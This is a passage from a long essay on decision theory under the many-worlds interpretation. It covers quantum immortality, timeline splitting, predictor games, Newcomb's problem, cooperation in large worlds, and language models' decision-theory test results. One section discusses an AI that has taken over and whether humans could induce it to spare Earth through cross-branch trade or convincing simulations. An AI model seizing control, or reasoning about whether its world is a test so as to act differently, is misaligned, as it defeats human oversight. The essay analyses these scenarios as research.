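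An agent could treat copies within one branch differently from copies in different branches, though both sides of the dispute tend to treat them as the same issue. Within each branch, it could value every distinct experience once, however many computers run it, and then add up the branches' values in proportion to their weights. This agent would choose the ten different people over the 910 Alices, and because it is weight-linear, it would make the same choices under collapse. The amplitude argument does not count against it, because it uses amplitudes to compare branches and a separate rule to value what each one contains. A believer in Ignore-Copies may still find it mysterious that one experience should have more weight than another, but that is an objection to many worlds rather than to the agent's choices.

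An agent that also ignores copies across branches has a much worse problem. A commenter on the post describes a computer that uses a quantum device to fill its memory with random numbers and then runs them as a program. If many worlds is true, every program that fits in the memory runs in some branch. All experiences that such a computer could produce therefore exist already, and nothing anyone does can add to them. The post's author first thought that many worlds didn't imply such a large universe, but accepted the argument and now hopes that many worlds and Ignore-Copies are not both true. For an agent that believed both and ignored weights, every option would be equally good, so it couldn't use this position to make a decision, even if each step towards it seemed plausible.

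### Quantum Russian roulette

In quantum Russian roulette, a measurement decides whether the player dies instantly or survives unharmed. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* traces the idea to a book by the physicist Euan Squires. If many worlds is true, the player survives in one branch and dies in the other. Nobody experiences being dead, so the player can only observe survival. Some Everettians, including the physicist Max Tegmark, conclude that the player should always expect to survive. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau reject this view, which is known as quantum immortality.

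The idea requires an unusual utility function. Suppose the player's present life has a value of 100, the prize for playing would raise it to 101, and death has a value of 0. With equal weights, a weight-linear agent values the game at ½ × 101 + ½ × 0 = 50.5 and refuses to play. A believer in quantum immortality leaves the fatal branches out and averages over the rest:

(sum of wᵢuᵢ over the branches with survivors) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over the same branches)

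The game is now worth 101, so the agent plays. It would play for the same prize even if the fatal branches had 99.9% of the weight. Suppose it values having no successors anywhere at 0. If it believed in collapse, or if a digit of pi decided the same result for every branch, it would face an even chance of having no successors. It would then value the game at 50.5 and refuse.

The philosopher Peter Lewis argued that belief in many worlds leads to choices of this kind. In his version, someone must choose between spending an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, with a 50% chance of dying, and risking an unpleasant punishment for declining. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, replies that Lewis has assumed people should consider only the outcomes their successors experience. They could just as well consider every outcome, including those in which they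 have no successor. They would then stay out of the box for the ordinary reason that death is very bad.

Papineau finds no justification for Lewis's assumption. He rejects the argument that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any is neither good nor bad. A person can sensibly want their secret garden to flourish after their death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if a future is valuable because of the experiences it contains, a future without them is worse than one with them. Someone who thought that death didn't matter would also get in the box if there were only one world, so many worlds would make no difference to their choice.

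Another possible justification is that the survivor will be certain of having survived. Papineau answers that this certainty comes only later. Before the hour begins, survival has a probability of 50%, and the later certainty of one's only successor doesn't raise it. He also considers the view that a branch exists only if there is a mind in it, which would mean there is no branch where the person is dead. On the decoherence account, branches don't depend on minds, so there is such a branch.

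*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends believers in quantum immortality by narrowing their claim. They can still care about their families' grief or what happens to their garden. They leave out the branches where they don't survive only when valuing their own experiences. The paper compares this to someone asking what kind of home they could give a child if they had one. Futures without a child are irrelevant to that question, and nobody would count them as zeros in the average. In the same way, believers can ask what their successors will experience, given that they have some.

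The paper argues that opponents can't show this attitude to be irrational without adding something to the physics. One possible addition is a fact about identity, beyond the physical and psychological facts, that places each person on a particular branch from the start, so that some players were doomed before the measurement. Carroll and others reject such facts. Another is a basic principle that a rational person must care about every branch. Carroll's own objections are that many people dread sudden death for its own sake, and that one successor's gains don't compensate another for a loss. Wallace dislikes the idea of quantum immortality but doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against it. The paper adds that his theorem can't settle the matter, because it starts with a list of rewards, and the dispute is about whether death belongs on that list.

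The theorem's axioms conflict with averaging over survivors, even though the theorem doesn't define what a reward is. One axiom requires preferences to stay the same when the acts change slightly. An agent who averages over survivors values the game at 101 if any branch has a survivor, however small that branch's weight, and at 0 if none does. Raising the weight of survival from zero to a trillionth therefore raises the game's value from 0 to 101, and raising it further to a half adds nothing.

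The agent can also disagree with its own successors. Suppose it is about to measure an electron with equal weights. If the result is "down", it will have a life worth 10. If the result is "up", it will have a life worth 60, plus an offer to play quantum Russian roulette at even odds for a life worth 70. The successor who sees "up" will compare 70 with 60 and accept. But before the measurement, accepting leads to an average of

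(¼ × 70 + ½ × 10) ÷ ¾ = 30

whereas refusing leads to ½ × 60 + ½ × 10 = 35. The agent therefore wants its successor to refuse, because deaths in the "up" branches would leave the worse lives as a larger share of the survivors. They would agree if the successor kept including the "down" branch in its average. But someone who is interested only in what they can expect to experience next has no reason to do that.

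Real methods of killing are also less reliable than the one in the thought experiment, and can leave the player injured. Suppose a device kills the player in 99.9% of branches by weight, leaves them badly injured in 0.05%, and fails to fire in the other 0.05%. Half of the survivors, by weight, are then injured. If an injured life has a value of 20 and an unharmed one has a value of 101, the survivors' average is (20 + 101)/2 = 60.5, and even an agent that counts only survivors should refuse to play. The more reliably a device kills, the more its malfunctions matter to such an agent.

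### Whether survivors would change their minds

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* tries to avoid these complications with a story about vacuum decay, a possible event in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches without warning. In the story, people have relied on a new kind of fusion reactor for more than twenty years when physicists discover that the reactors should have destroyed the world almost immediately. The best explanation anyone can find is that the reactors have destroyed it in nearly every branch. Switching them off at once would cause famine and war. Many people are terrified at first, but the fear fades, and a generation grows up expecting to survive. The paper suggests that this generation's attitude is easier to live with than Carroll's, and that this is a respectable basis for choosing between them if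 reason doesn't settle the dispute.

The story makes it plausible that survivors would calm down, but people also get used to real dangers, such as living next to a volcano. The paper acknowledges that a tendency to treat familiar conditions as normal might explain the change, but interprets it as evidence of what people really want. That interpretation is hard to accept when the method takes only the survivors' views into account. The people in the story had good reason to stop the reactors when they first learned the facts, and nothing they learned later made the deaths in the other branches fewer or less bad.

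A related dispute is whether surviving such odds is evidence for many worlds. Papineau thinks it isn't, because a survivor has learned that they themselves survived, which is no more likely under many worlds than under collapse. The paper compares this with the philosopher Roger White's objection to the idea that many universes explain why the constants of physics permit life. White objects that other universes make it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. The paper argues that the many Everettians who find the multiverse explanation attractive can't comfortably use Papineau's reply. It also says that the reply presupposes a special fact about which person the survivor is. But counting survival as evidence has a problem too. A survival that had a 1% chance is equally surprising to an onlooker under both theories, so the survivor and the onlooker could share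 everything they know and still disagree about physics.

### One artist and one scientist

Suppose someone would like to be an artist and a scientist but has time for only one career. If they believe in many worlds, they can choose by tossing a quantum coin, so that they have a successor in each career. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes a similar example from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time lets a quantum coin decide.

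This preference needn't ignore weight. Suppose the agent values a life in science at 1 and a life in art at 0.8, and multiplies each by the square root of the total weight of the branches that contain it. If a share w of the weight goes to science, the result is

√w + 0.8 × √(1 − w)

A guaranteed career in science is worth 1 and a guaranteed career in art is worth 0.8. If the agent believes in many worlds, its best option is a quantum coin that gives science about 61% of the branch weight, which is worth 1.28. If it believes in collapse, the same coin leads to only one career and has an expected value of about 0.92, so the agent chooses science. The agent that believes in many worlds also chooses science if the only coin available would land the same way in every branch.

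The paper objects that the student won't get what they wanted, because one successor will study only physics and the other only history, and neither will have the pleasure of doing both. This is a good objection if the student wants a life that includes both subjects. But it doesn't apply to a student who wants both lives to exist, as a parent might be pleased to have one child in each profession without thinking that either child had two careers. That student can understand exactly what the coin does and still want to use it. But both successors have to keep wanting both lives to exist, as in Elga's example of the physicist and the musician.

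The wish is less stable if the person cares only that each life exists in some branch. Small chance events throughout their childhood will already have led to some branches in which they became an artist and others in which they became a scientist, so a quantum coin can't add a missing kind of life. It can give art more weight among the branches that follow from today's decision, but that is a reason to use it only if the person cares about that weight.

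### Splitting the timeline against extinction

The proposal to use quantum coins for decisions that affect human survival comes from the same wish for variety. Suppose humanity can follow one of two policies, and each has a 50% chance of leading to extinction because of some unknown fact that is the same in every branch. If the two facts are independent and a quantum coin decides which policy each branch follows, the probability that at least one group of branches survives is 75% (1 − ½ × ½). The expected weight of the surviving branches remains 50%. With ten such policies, the probability that some group survives rises to 99.9%, but the expected weight is still 50%.

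An agent that wants humanity to survive somewhere might therefore follow a worse policy in some branches to add variety. Suppose the second policy has a 60% risk of extinction. Splitting the weight equally between the two policies gives a 70% probability that humanity survives in some branches, compared with 50% for the better policy alone, but it lowers the expected surviving weight from 50% to 45%. A weight-linear agent would follow the better policy everywhere.

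The random choice has to affect the danger. Choosing the colour of a house with a quantum coin would not stop an asteroid already on course to hit the Earth. The proposal therefore focuses on large decisions, such as whether to fund a major AI company. Another version would spread quantum randomness more widely, for example through websites that supply random numbers, in the hope that many small differences will add up and protect against dangers nobody has foreseen. The drawback of both versions is that choosing at random sometimes means choosing the option that looked worse.

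The main objection is that ordinary chance events already spread outcomes so widely that some branches will almost certainly survive without the coin. If so, for an agent that wants at least one surviving branch, the single policy's probability of success is close to 100% rather than 50%, and the coin adds almost nothing.

Defenders of the proposal reply that without a deliberate split, the branches in which humanity survives may be very strange. If AI causes a catastrophe in nearly every ordinary branch, humanity might survive only where a series of researchers happened to die just before completing the dangerous system. A quantum coin could add less strange branches, in which people chose a different policy and it worked. But an agent that only wants humanity to exist in some branch has no reason to prefer a normal branch to a strange one.

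An agent could instead want at least a tenth of the total weight to survive. The original calculation then works, because the lucky exceptions have far too little weight to reach a tenth, and following both policies raises the probability of success from 50% to 75%. But this agent would sacrifice a lot to raise the surviving weight from 9% to 11% and nothing to raise it from 11% to 90%, and it is hard to justify caring so much about that threshold. An agent who wants the first surviving branches to matter most, without such a sudden step, will value something like the square root of the surviving weight. That agent has a reason to split the timeline but also prefers 90% to 11%.

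## Decision procedures that respond to other branches

Nearly every agent discussed so far whose choices changed with its belief in many worlds had an unusual utility function. A weight-linear agent's choices can also depend on that belief if the agent considers what others predict about it or how similar agents decide.

### The predictor's coin

One reply to mako yass's question on LessWrong describes a game with a predictor who can work out what an agent would do. The predictor tosses a quantum coin with equal weights. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for £1. On heads, the agent receives £100 only if it would have handed over the £1 on tails. Suppose the agent knows these rules and its utility equals its money.

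Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × £100 − ½ × £1 = £49.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent £1. The predictor needn't be perfect for this conflict to arise. If the prediction is right with probability q, a policy of paying is worth 50q − 0.5 and a policy of refusing is worth 50(1 − q), so paying is the better policy when q is above 50.5%.

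Whether the agent pays after tails depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to rank its options. Causal decision theory ranks them by their effects. Handing over £1 on tails has no effect on a prediction made on heads, so a causal agent refuses to pay, regardless of what it believes about physics. Before the toss, however, it would sign a binding contract to pay, because the contract would influence the prediction.

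An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it saw the coin, so it always pays. If collapse is true, it gives up £1 even though the heads outcome that made the policy attractive never happened.

A third agent updates on the result, so it ignores possibilities it knows did not occur, but it counts any prediction that depends on its choice as a consequence of that choice. If this agent believes in collapse and sees tails, it concludes that nobody is deciding whether to pay out £100, so it refuses to pay. If it believes in many worlds, it thinks there is a heads branch of equal weight in which the predictor is working out whether the agent will pay. Its counterpart in that branch receives £100 if the agent pays and nothing if it refuses, so it pays. This is the kind of agent mako yass was looking for, since it is not pointedly irrational and its choice depends on the physics.

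The agent doesn't need much confidence in many worlds. Suppose £1 in its own branch matters equally to it on either theory. Paying then costs £1 for certain and brings £100 with a probability equal to its credence in many worlds, so it pays when that credence is above 1%.

Replacing the coin with an unknown digit of pi shows that the third agent responds to branches and not just to the predictor. In this version, the agent learns that the digit is odd, and the predictor asks for £1. The predictor would have paid the £100 if the digit had been even.

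| Agent | Quantum coin, believes in collapse | Quantum coin, believes in many worlds | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless, judging policies from before it knew the coin or the digit | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Updates, but counts predictions in every branch it believes in | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

The third agent must value what happens in branches it will never see. Carroll would turn down the philanthropist's offer once he had seen "down", and anyone who shares that attitude will also refuse the predictor, even if they are certain of many worlds. An altruist who wants the money to feed hungry people, and cares about hungry people in every branch, has a reason to pay.

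A weight-linear agent can have this attitude, because its sum can either include or leave out branches that have already separated from its own. Including them usually makes no difference, because the agent's actions don't affect them, so they add the same amount to the value of every option. In the predictor's game, however, the amount they add depends on the agent's choice. After tails, a believer in collapse drops the heads outcome from the sum and a believer in many worlds keeps it, so the earlier proof that belief in many worlds changes nothing doesn't apply.

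### Newcomb's problem and near-copies

The game is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the problem, in which an agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a nearly perfect predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. A causal agent takes both, because the money is already in place and box A adds $1,000 either way.

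Evidential decision theory instead recommends the act that would be the best news about how much the agent will get. Someone who takes only box B can expect about $1,000,000, and someone who takes both about $1,000, so an evidential agent takes only box B. It doesn't need to believe in other branches to do this, because the boxes are in its own branch. In the coin game, an evidential agent that has seen tails will pay only if it believes in many worlds and cares about the heads branch, because its paying would be good news about that branch. The evidential agent is therefore one version of the third agent.

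Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. An agent following this theory also takes only box B, but because the theory is updateless, the agent pays in the coin game even under collapse.

Similar reasoning applies to a partner who thinks as the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), defecting looks less attractive to someone who knows that the other player nearly always makes the same decision. If the probability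 that both decide the same way is m, an evidential agent values cooperating at 3m and defecting at m + 5(1 − m), so it cooperates when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of thinking superrationality in the 1980s.

### Cooperation without contact

Agents in separate branches can't exchange messages or goods, but each could promote the other's goals because it expects the other to do the same. Caspar Oesterheld introduced this idea in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality", according to *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, and its supporters now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

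Suppose there are two kinds of civilisation, in branches of equal total weight. One wants minds that enjoy friendship, and the other wants minds that enjoy sporting success. Each can produce 1 unit of what it wants, or it can create teams of friends who win matches together, which provide 0.75 units of what each kind wants. If everyone creates teams, each kind gets 0.75 units from its own branches and 0.75 from the other's, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1. Cooperation can also benefit agents if they are better able to achieve each other's goals than their own, or if the first resources spent on a goal achieve more than later ones.

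An agent deciding whether to cooperate must also consider the agents elsewhere that share its goals, because its decision is evidence about theirs too, and each of them gives up 0.25 units by cooperating. Suppose its cooperating makes cooperation 40 percentage points more likely among agents of the other kind and 80 points more likely among its own. Its goals gain 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 units and lose 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so it should cooperate. If the first figure is 20 points instead of 40, the gain is only 0.15 and it should not. In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the increase in probability among like-minded agents is more than three times the increase among the others.

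In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL may give humans and early AI systems no practical guidance, and DiGiovanni thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences.

Another reason to expect weak correlations is that someone who cooperates because of an argument about similar agents is no longer very similar to the many agents who have never considered that argument, so the decision is evidence mainly about those who have. Some people think that even a difference in mood could break the correlation. Others think two agents only need to follow the same decision theory, since both then face the same abstract choice, and people with very different values often agree about decision theory. Anyone deciding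 whether to act on ECL mainly needs to know how strong these correlations are, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

If more cooperation is good for a group of agents, they have reason to cooperate whether or not another agent joins them. So an agent that stays out because it doesn't want to encourage cooperation that also helps agents with opposing goals would lose its own share of the benefits without depriving them of theirs.

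Very little of this depends on many worlds. The observable universe is about 93 billion light years across, and measurements of the curvature of space suggest that the whole universe is either infinite or at least 250 times larger. On the standard account of inflation, a period of rapid expansion before the big bang, there are infinitely many other regions like our own universe. Civilisations too far away for any signal to reach us could be partners in ECL, just as those in other branches could. Someone who believes in collapse but thinks space is vast enough to contain copies of the predictor's game also has the third agent's reason to pay, because the coin will have landed heads in about half of those copies. Coming to believe in many worlds makes a difference mainly to someone who previously thought the universe was small.

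Branches have some advantages as partners. One that separated from ours recently contains people with the same history and languages, so it is easier to guess what they want. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also tentatively suggests that even causal decision theory might support something like ECL between branches. This could work through commitments, because an agent that binds itself before a quantum event causes its successors in every resulting branch to be bound, as with the contract in the coin game. A commitment made on Earth could not bind agents in a galaxy beyond our horizon.

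### Whether a victorious AI would spare humanity

Some people hope for a trade between branches in which humans keep control of advanced AI and branches in which they lose it. An AI that had taken over would leave the people in its branch alive, and in return humans who had kept control in other branches would devote some of their resources to that AI's goals. Soares (writing as So8res) rejects such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He thinks people are confused if they suppose that agents that follow functional or updateless decision theory are friendly to each other. His example is the suggestion that an AI that wants only paperclips would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

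Branch weights determine how many planets humans must turn into paperclips for such a trade to benefit the AI. Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and counts those in each branch in proportion to that branch's weight. It wins in branches of total weight *a*, and humans win in branches of total weight *h*. By sparing the Earth, the AI gives up one planet in each of its own branches. If humans turn *N* planets into paperclips in each of theirs, the AI comes out ahead when *N* × *h* is greater than *a*. If humans win in 20% of the total weight and the AI wins in the rest, humans must convert more than four planets. If humans win in only 1%, they must convert more than 99.

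In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) quotes several objections that Soares made to this proposal in online comments. One is that a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20% of branches, because the chance may reflect uncertainty about something common to all branches, such as how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. If the problem is too hard, humans may fail in almost every branch. Soares imagines that success is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away", which would make the weight of the successful branches smaller by a factor of 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². If the humans there controlled 10²² stars and gave the AI all of them, the AI would value the gift at about a quarter of a star in its own branches.

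Matolcsi replies that the relevant branches could have separated from ours 200 years ago rather than today, and that people in some of them might have been much better prepared. This reply helps if a more careful civilisation could have solved the problem, but not if the problem is equally hard for everyone.

Soares also objects that successful humans would not know which AI to give planets to. Perhaps 1% of the branches contain an AI that makes paperclips, another 1% contain one that makes giant gold obelisks, and so on. But having many AIs doesn't increase the total number of planets humans must give up. If humans succeed in 1% of the weight and 99 different AIs each win in 1%, humans need to give each AI a little over one planet, which is again just over 99 planets in total. The main difficulty is guessing what all 99 AIs want.

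A third objection is that the successful humans might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible. In the 1% example, they would give up more than 99 planets in branches with 1% of the weight to save one planet in branches with 99% of it, which is a small net loss. Matolcsi would still make the trade, because he cares more about his friends and their children staying alive than about a few extra planets. For the trade to happen, only some people in a successful civilisation would need to feel the same way and control enough resources.

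The AI must meet the same conditions as in the coin game. It must want paperclips in branches it will never see, and it must treat its choice as settling what the humans there predict about it. A causal AI would see no reason to spare anyone. An updateless AI might keep its side of the bargain even if it believed in collapse and knew that no successful humans existed, just as it would pay £1 after tails. Belief in many worlds is therefore decisive only for an AI that updates on having won.

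Matolcsi's main proposal is instead for successful humans to run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, so convincing that a young AI inside one cannot tell it from reality. If the simulated AI takes over, it passes the test by permanently modifying itself to leave the humans on its Earth alone, before it becomes clever enough to investigate whether its world is real. Its reward is ten planets outside the simulation. If it fails, it can expect at most a server to run on. Suppose a real AI assigns probability p to being in such a simulation. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so it should spare the Earth when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

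Matolcsi regards this as essentially the same idea as trade between possible worlds, but it requires much less of the AI. A causal agent would accept the argument, because passing the test would cause it to receive the planets. It needn't care about other branches or believe that they exist. Even if the wave function collapses, an AI that seems to have defeated humanity can still suspect that humanity actually won and is simulating it. With simulations, the humans also don't have to guess, because they can observe which AI they have created and find out what it wants.

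Soares has said that he sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi answers that a civilisation descended from humans would have at least as much reason as anyone else to simulate this period of history. He also says the plan could fail if the AI thinks of too many other possible simulators, dismisses the idea, or kills a large part of humanity while taking over. Leaving the Earth habitable might also slow the AI's expansion into space. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach. Three galaxies are far more than ten planets, but only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so Matolcsi thinks a successful civilisation could compensate the AI for the loss.

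### How language models decide

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. Some test understanding, such as what causal decision theory would recommend. Others ask what the model itself would do when causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Models that understood the theories better tended to prefer the evidential answers.

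Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models, whose understanding and agreement with evidential decision theory both increased when they spent longer on a question. The dataset's makers later reported that the correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause. Possible causes include training on online discussions of decision theory and training that involves several agents. Some argue that reinforcement learning should instead push models away from evidential decision theory, because it rewards acts that cause high scores.

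The models may not be following evidential decision theory. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90, it concluded that the recommendation agreed with evidential decision theory, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory instead, and it chose their shared answer in 10.

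One of those 12 cases concerned a blackmail letter. A perfect predictor writes to the agent only if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal is about to cost the agent $150 million, or the agent will pay $100 million on receiving the letter. After receiving the letter, paying would be evidence that there was no scandal, but it wouldn't prevent one. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a policy of paying costs $100.5 million on average and a policy of refusing costs $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recalled the answer they favour, so its choice may repeat that answer rather than show how it would act. Wording can also matter. Fable 5 took both boxes in one version of Newcomb's problem, but only one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

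Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma instead. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, but never at the highest levels. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random.

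The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. They mostly tried to maximise their own payoff and rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff. At high levels of similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning contained superrational arguments. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players, and some of the cooperation that did occur was poorly founded. Three models cooperated even when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. A model so easily persuaded that another agent resembles it might also overestimate its links with agents in other branches, and it could never check those links.

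None of these experiments tested whether a model's choice depends on whether it believes in many worlds. A test of this would have to separate models that update on what they see from models that are updateless, and the 2024 dataset hardly does so. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, members of the team behind the dataset explained that evidential and functional decision theory agree on almost all of its questions. One of the few exceptions is counterfactual mugging, the predictor's coin game played with an ordinary coin. The team tentatively plans to add more questions of this kind. When researchers ask models directly, the models typically state a preference for functional or updateless decision theory over an evidential theory that updates. A model that acted on that preference would pay the predictor £1 whether it believed in many worlds or in collapse.

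## Whether coherence arguments rule out branch-sensitive agents

A common argument in AI safety is that a very capable AI would not have preferences that let others take its money for nothing, so it would maximise expected utility. Arguments like this are called coherence arguments. If they also showed that the agent must be weight-linear, we would not need to expect a powerful agent to care about equality between branches or about surviving in at least one. Whether they show this depends on what counts as an outcome.

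### Two ways to apply the theorem

Coherence arguments usually rest on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives expected utility from independence and three other conditions. The theorem doesn't specify what the outcomes of the lotteries are, so a believer in many worlds can choose what to count as an outcome.

One option is to treat what happens inside a single branch as an outcome and the branch weights as probabilities. A quantum coin that produces 2.2 million good lives on heads and none on tails is then a lottery between those two results. An agent whose preferences between such lotteries meet all four conditions is weight-linear, so every branch-sensitive agent violates at least one condition.

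The other option is to treat an outcome as a whole branching future, including every branch and its weight. Tossing the quantum coin then leads to one known future for an agent that knows the quantum state, so the toss isn't a lottery. The agent faces a lottery only when it is unsure which branching future is real, for instance because the result depends on a digit of pi it doesn't know. The theorem requires the agent to average over these possible futures, but it doesn't restrict the utility the agent assigns to each one. That utility could be the square root of the weighted total of lives, the mean minus 0.2 standard deviations, or 1 if any branch contains survivors and 0 otherwise. An agent with any of these utility functions meets all four conditions.

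The LessWrong post *utility functions and quantum mechanics* draws the same contrast. If quantum events are truly random, an agent has to average over the two results of a quantum coin toss. If the toss is just an operation on the state of the world, the agent may value the resulting state however it likes. The post then explains that people recover the ordinary rule by rewriting the four conditions to apply to quantum states. A commenter noticed that the rewritten conditions combine states in proportion to their weights, which doesn't give a legitimate quantum state, because amplitudes depend on the square roots of weights. The commenter proposed using density operators, which can represent probability distributions over quantum states. This fixes the algebra, but it doesn't explain why an agent should accept independence for branches.

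### Whether other branches can be irrelevant

The usual defence of independence is that the outcomes of a lottery exclude each other. *The Early Debates* illustrates this with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris and the other the same chance of a ticket to London, and at both agencies a customer might get vouchers for London theatres instead of a ticket. Nobody gets both a ticket and the vouchers, so someone who prefers Paris to London should still choose the Paris agency, even though the vouchers would be useful on a trip to London.

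Suppose many worlds is true and the agencies use quantum lotteries. A successor still cannot take the vouchers to London on the winning ticket, so a customer who cares only about using the prizes has no reason to change agencies. But every prize now goes to some successor, so a customer who wants all their successors to have equally good holidays may prefer Paris or London depending on what the other successors receive.

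Another LessWrong post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, makes a similar point about copies of a person within one world. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is. In the post's example, someone copies a sleeping person, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so both press C.

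How good "I receive vaccine A" is depends on what the other person receives. If the other person also receives vaccine A, vaccine B would have been better. One can instead assign a utility to the pair of vaccinations, but then the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. A quantum coin that gave vaccine A in one branch and vaccine B in the other would create the same situation. According to the post, independence makes sense when only one of several possible worlds is actual, but this reasoning does not extend to several places that all exist.

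*Utility functions and quantum mechanics* nevertheless defends independence for branches, on the ground that they don't interact. The post starts with a case in which independence looks wrong. Linearly polarised light is an equal superposition of left-handed and right-handed circularly polarised light. By independence, anyone indifferent between the two circular kinds must also be indifferent between circular and linear light, yet a person might simply want circularly polarised light. Decoherence, however, keeps noticeably different states of a person from interfering, so the post concludes that an agent as large as a person can treat weights as probabilities.

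Decoherence removes the physical reason for treating a combination as more than its parts, but an agent's values can still provide a reason, as a commenter shows with another example. A powerful being is simulating someone and offers them a year spent learning either the true theory of physics or how the mind works. The third option is to toss two quantum coins, which leads to physics in a quarter of the weight, the mind in another quarter, and immediate shutdown in the remaining half. If collapse is true, the third option is a 50% risk of death in return for not having to choose. If many worlds is true, it ensures that the person learns each subject in some branch, and the commenter asks why no one may accept shutdown in half the weight for that. The post's writer answered that it would be an awful trade. Most people would agree, but that doesn't show that an agent who accepts it is inconsistent.

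A believer in collapse might object that this makes independence too easy to escape. Someone in a single world could say that they care directly about the probabilities, and so value a fifty-fifty chance more than the average of its results. Price grants some analogy, but points out that people want good results, not results that were probable, whereas other branches contain more of the things that people already care about. Many worlds also requires those branches to exist, so an Everettian who cares about them adds nothing to the theory.

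### A plan that the agent later abandons

An agent that violates independence for branches may make a plan and then want to abandon it. One example is the agent that values a future at the weighted mean number of good lives minus 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose a quantum event has created two branches of equal weight. One contains 2.4 million good lives. In the other, the agent's successor must choose between a sure 1 million and a quantum coin toss that yields 0 or 2.4 million with equal weights.

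Before the split, the agent can work out which choice it wants its successor to make. If the successor takes the sure 1, the mean is 1.7 and the standard deviation 0.7, so the future is worth 1.7 − 0.14 = 1.56. If it takes the coin, three quarters of the weight has 2.4 and one quarter has 0, so the mean is 1.8, the standard deviation is about 1.04, and the future is worth 1.592. After the split, the successor might stop counting the branch it can no longer affect.

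| What the agent counts | Sure 1 | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 1.56 | 1.592 |
| Only the branch with the choice | 1 | 0.96 |

When the agent counts both branches, taking the sure 1 still leaves half the branch weight well below the other half, so avoiding the coin doesn't avoid inequality. The successor no longer counts the richer branch, so it sees no inequality in the sure 1 but some in the coin toss. It therefore takes the sure 1, although the agent wanted it to toss the coin.

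Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, argues that preferences like these are irrational. The argument uses two principles. The first is that a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers another available plan. The second is that rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. Before the split, the agent prefers the plan of tossing the coin, but at the moment of choice it prefers the sure 1. Whichever plan it follows, it prefers another at some point, so its preferences force it to violate the first principle, and by the second they are irrational. These two principles are enough to rule out a complete reversal like this one, but Gustafsson needs stronger assumptions to derive the form of independence used in the standard theorem, including that the agent can compare any two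 options.

A trader could also profit from the reversal. Suppose the agent foresees that its successor will take the sure 1, and the trader offers, for a fee of 0.02, to bind the successor to toss the coin. The fee is due before the split, so it reduces the amount in every branch. The agent pays because 1.592 − 0.02 = 1.572 is more than 1.56, and it would pay up to about 0.032. If its successor had kept to the plan, the agent would have had the same coin toss for free and been 0.02 richer in every branch.

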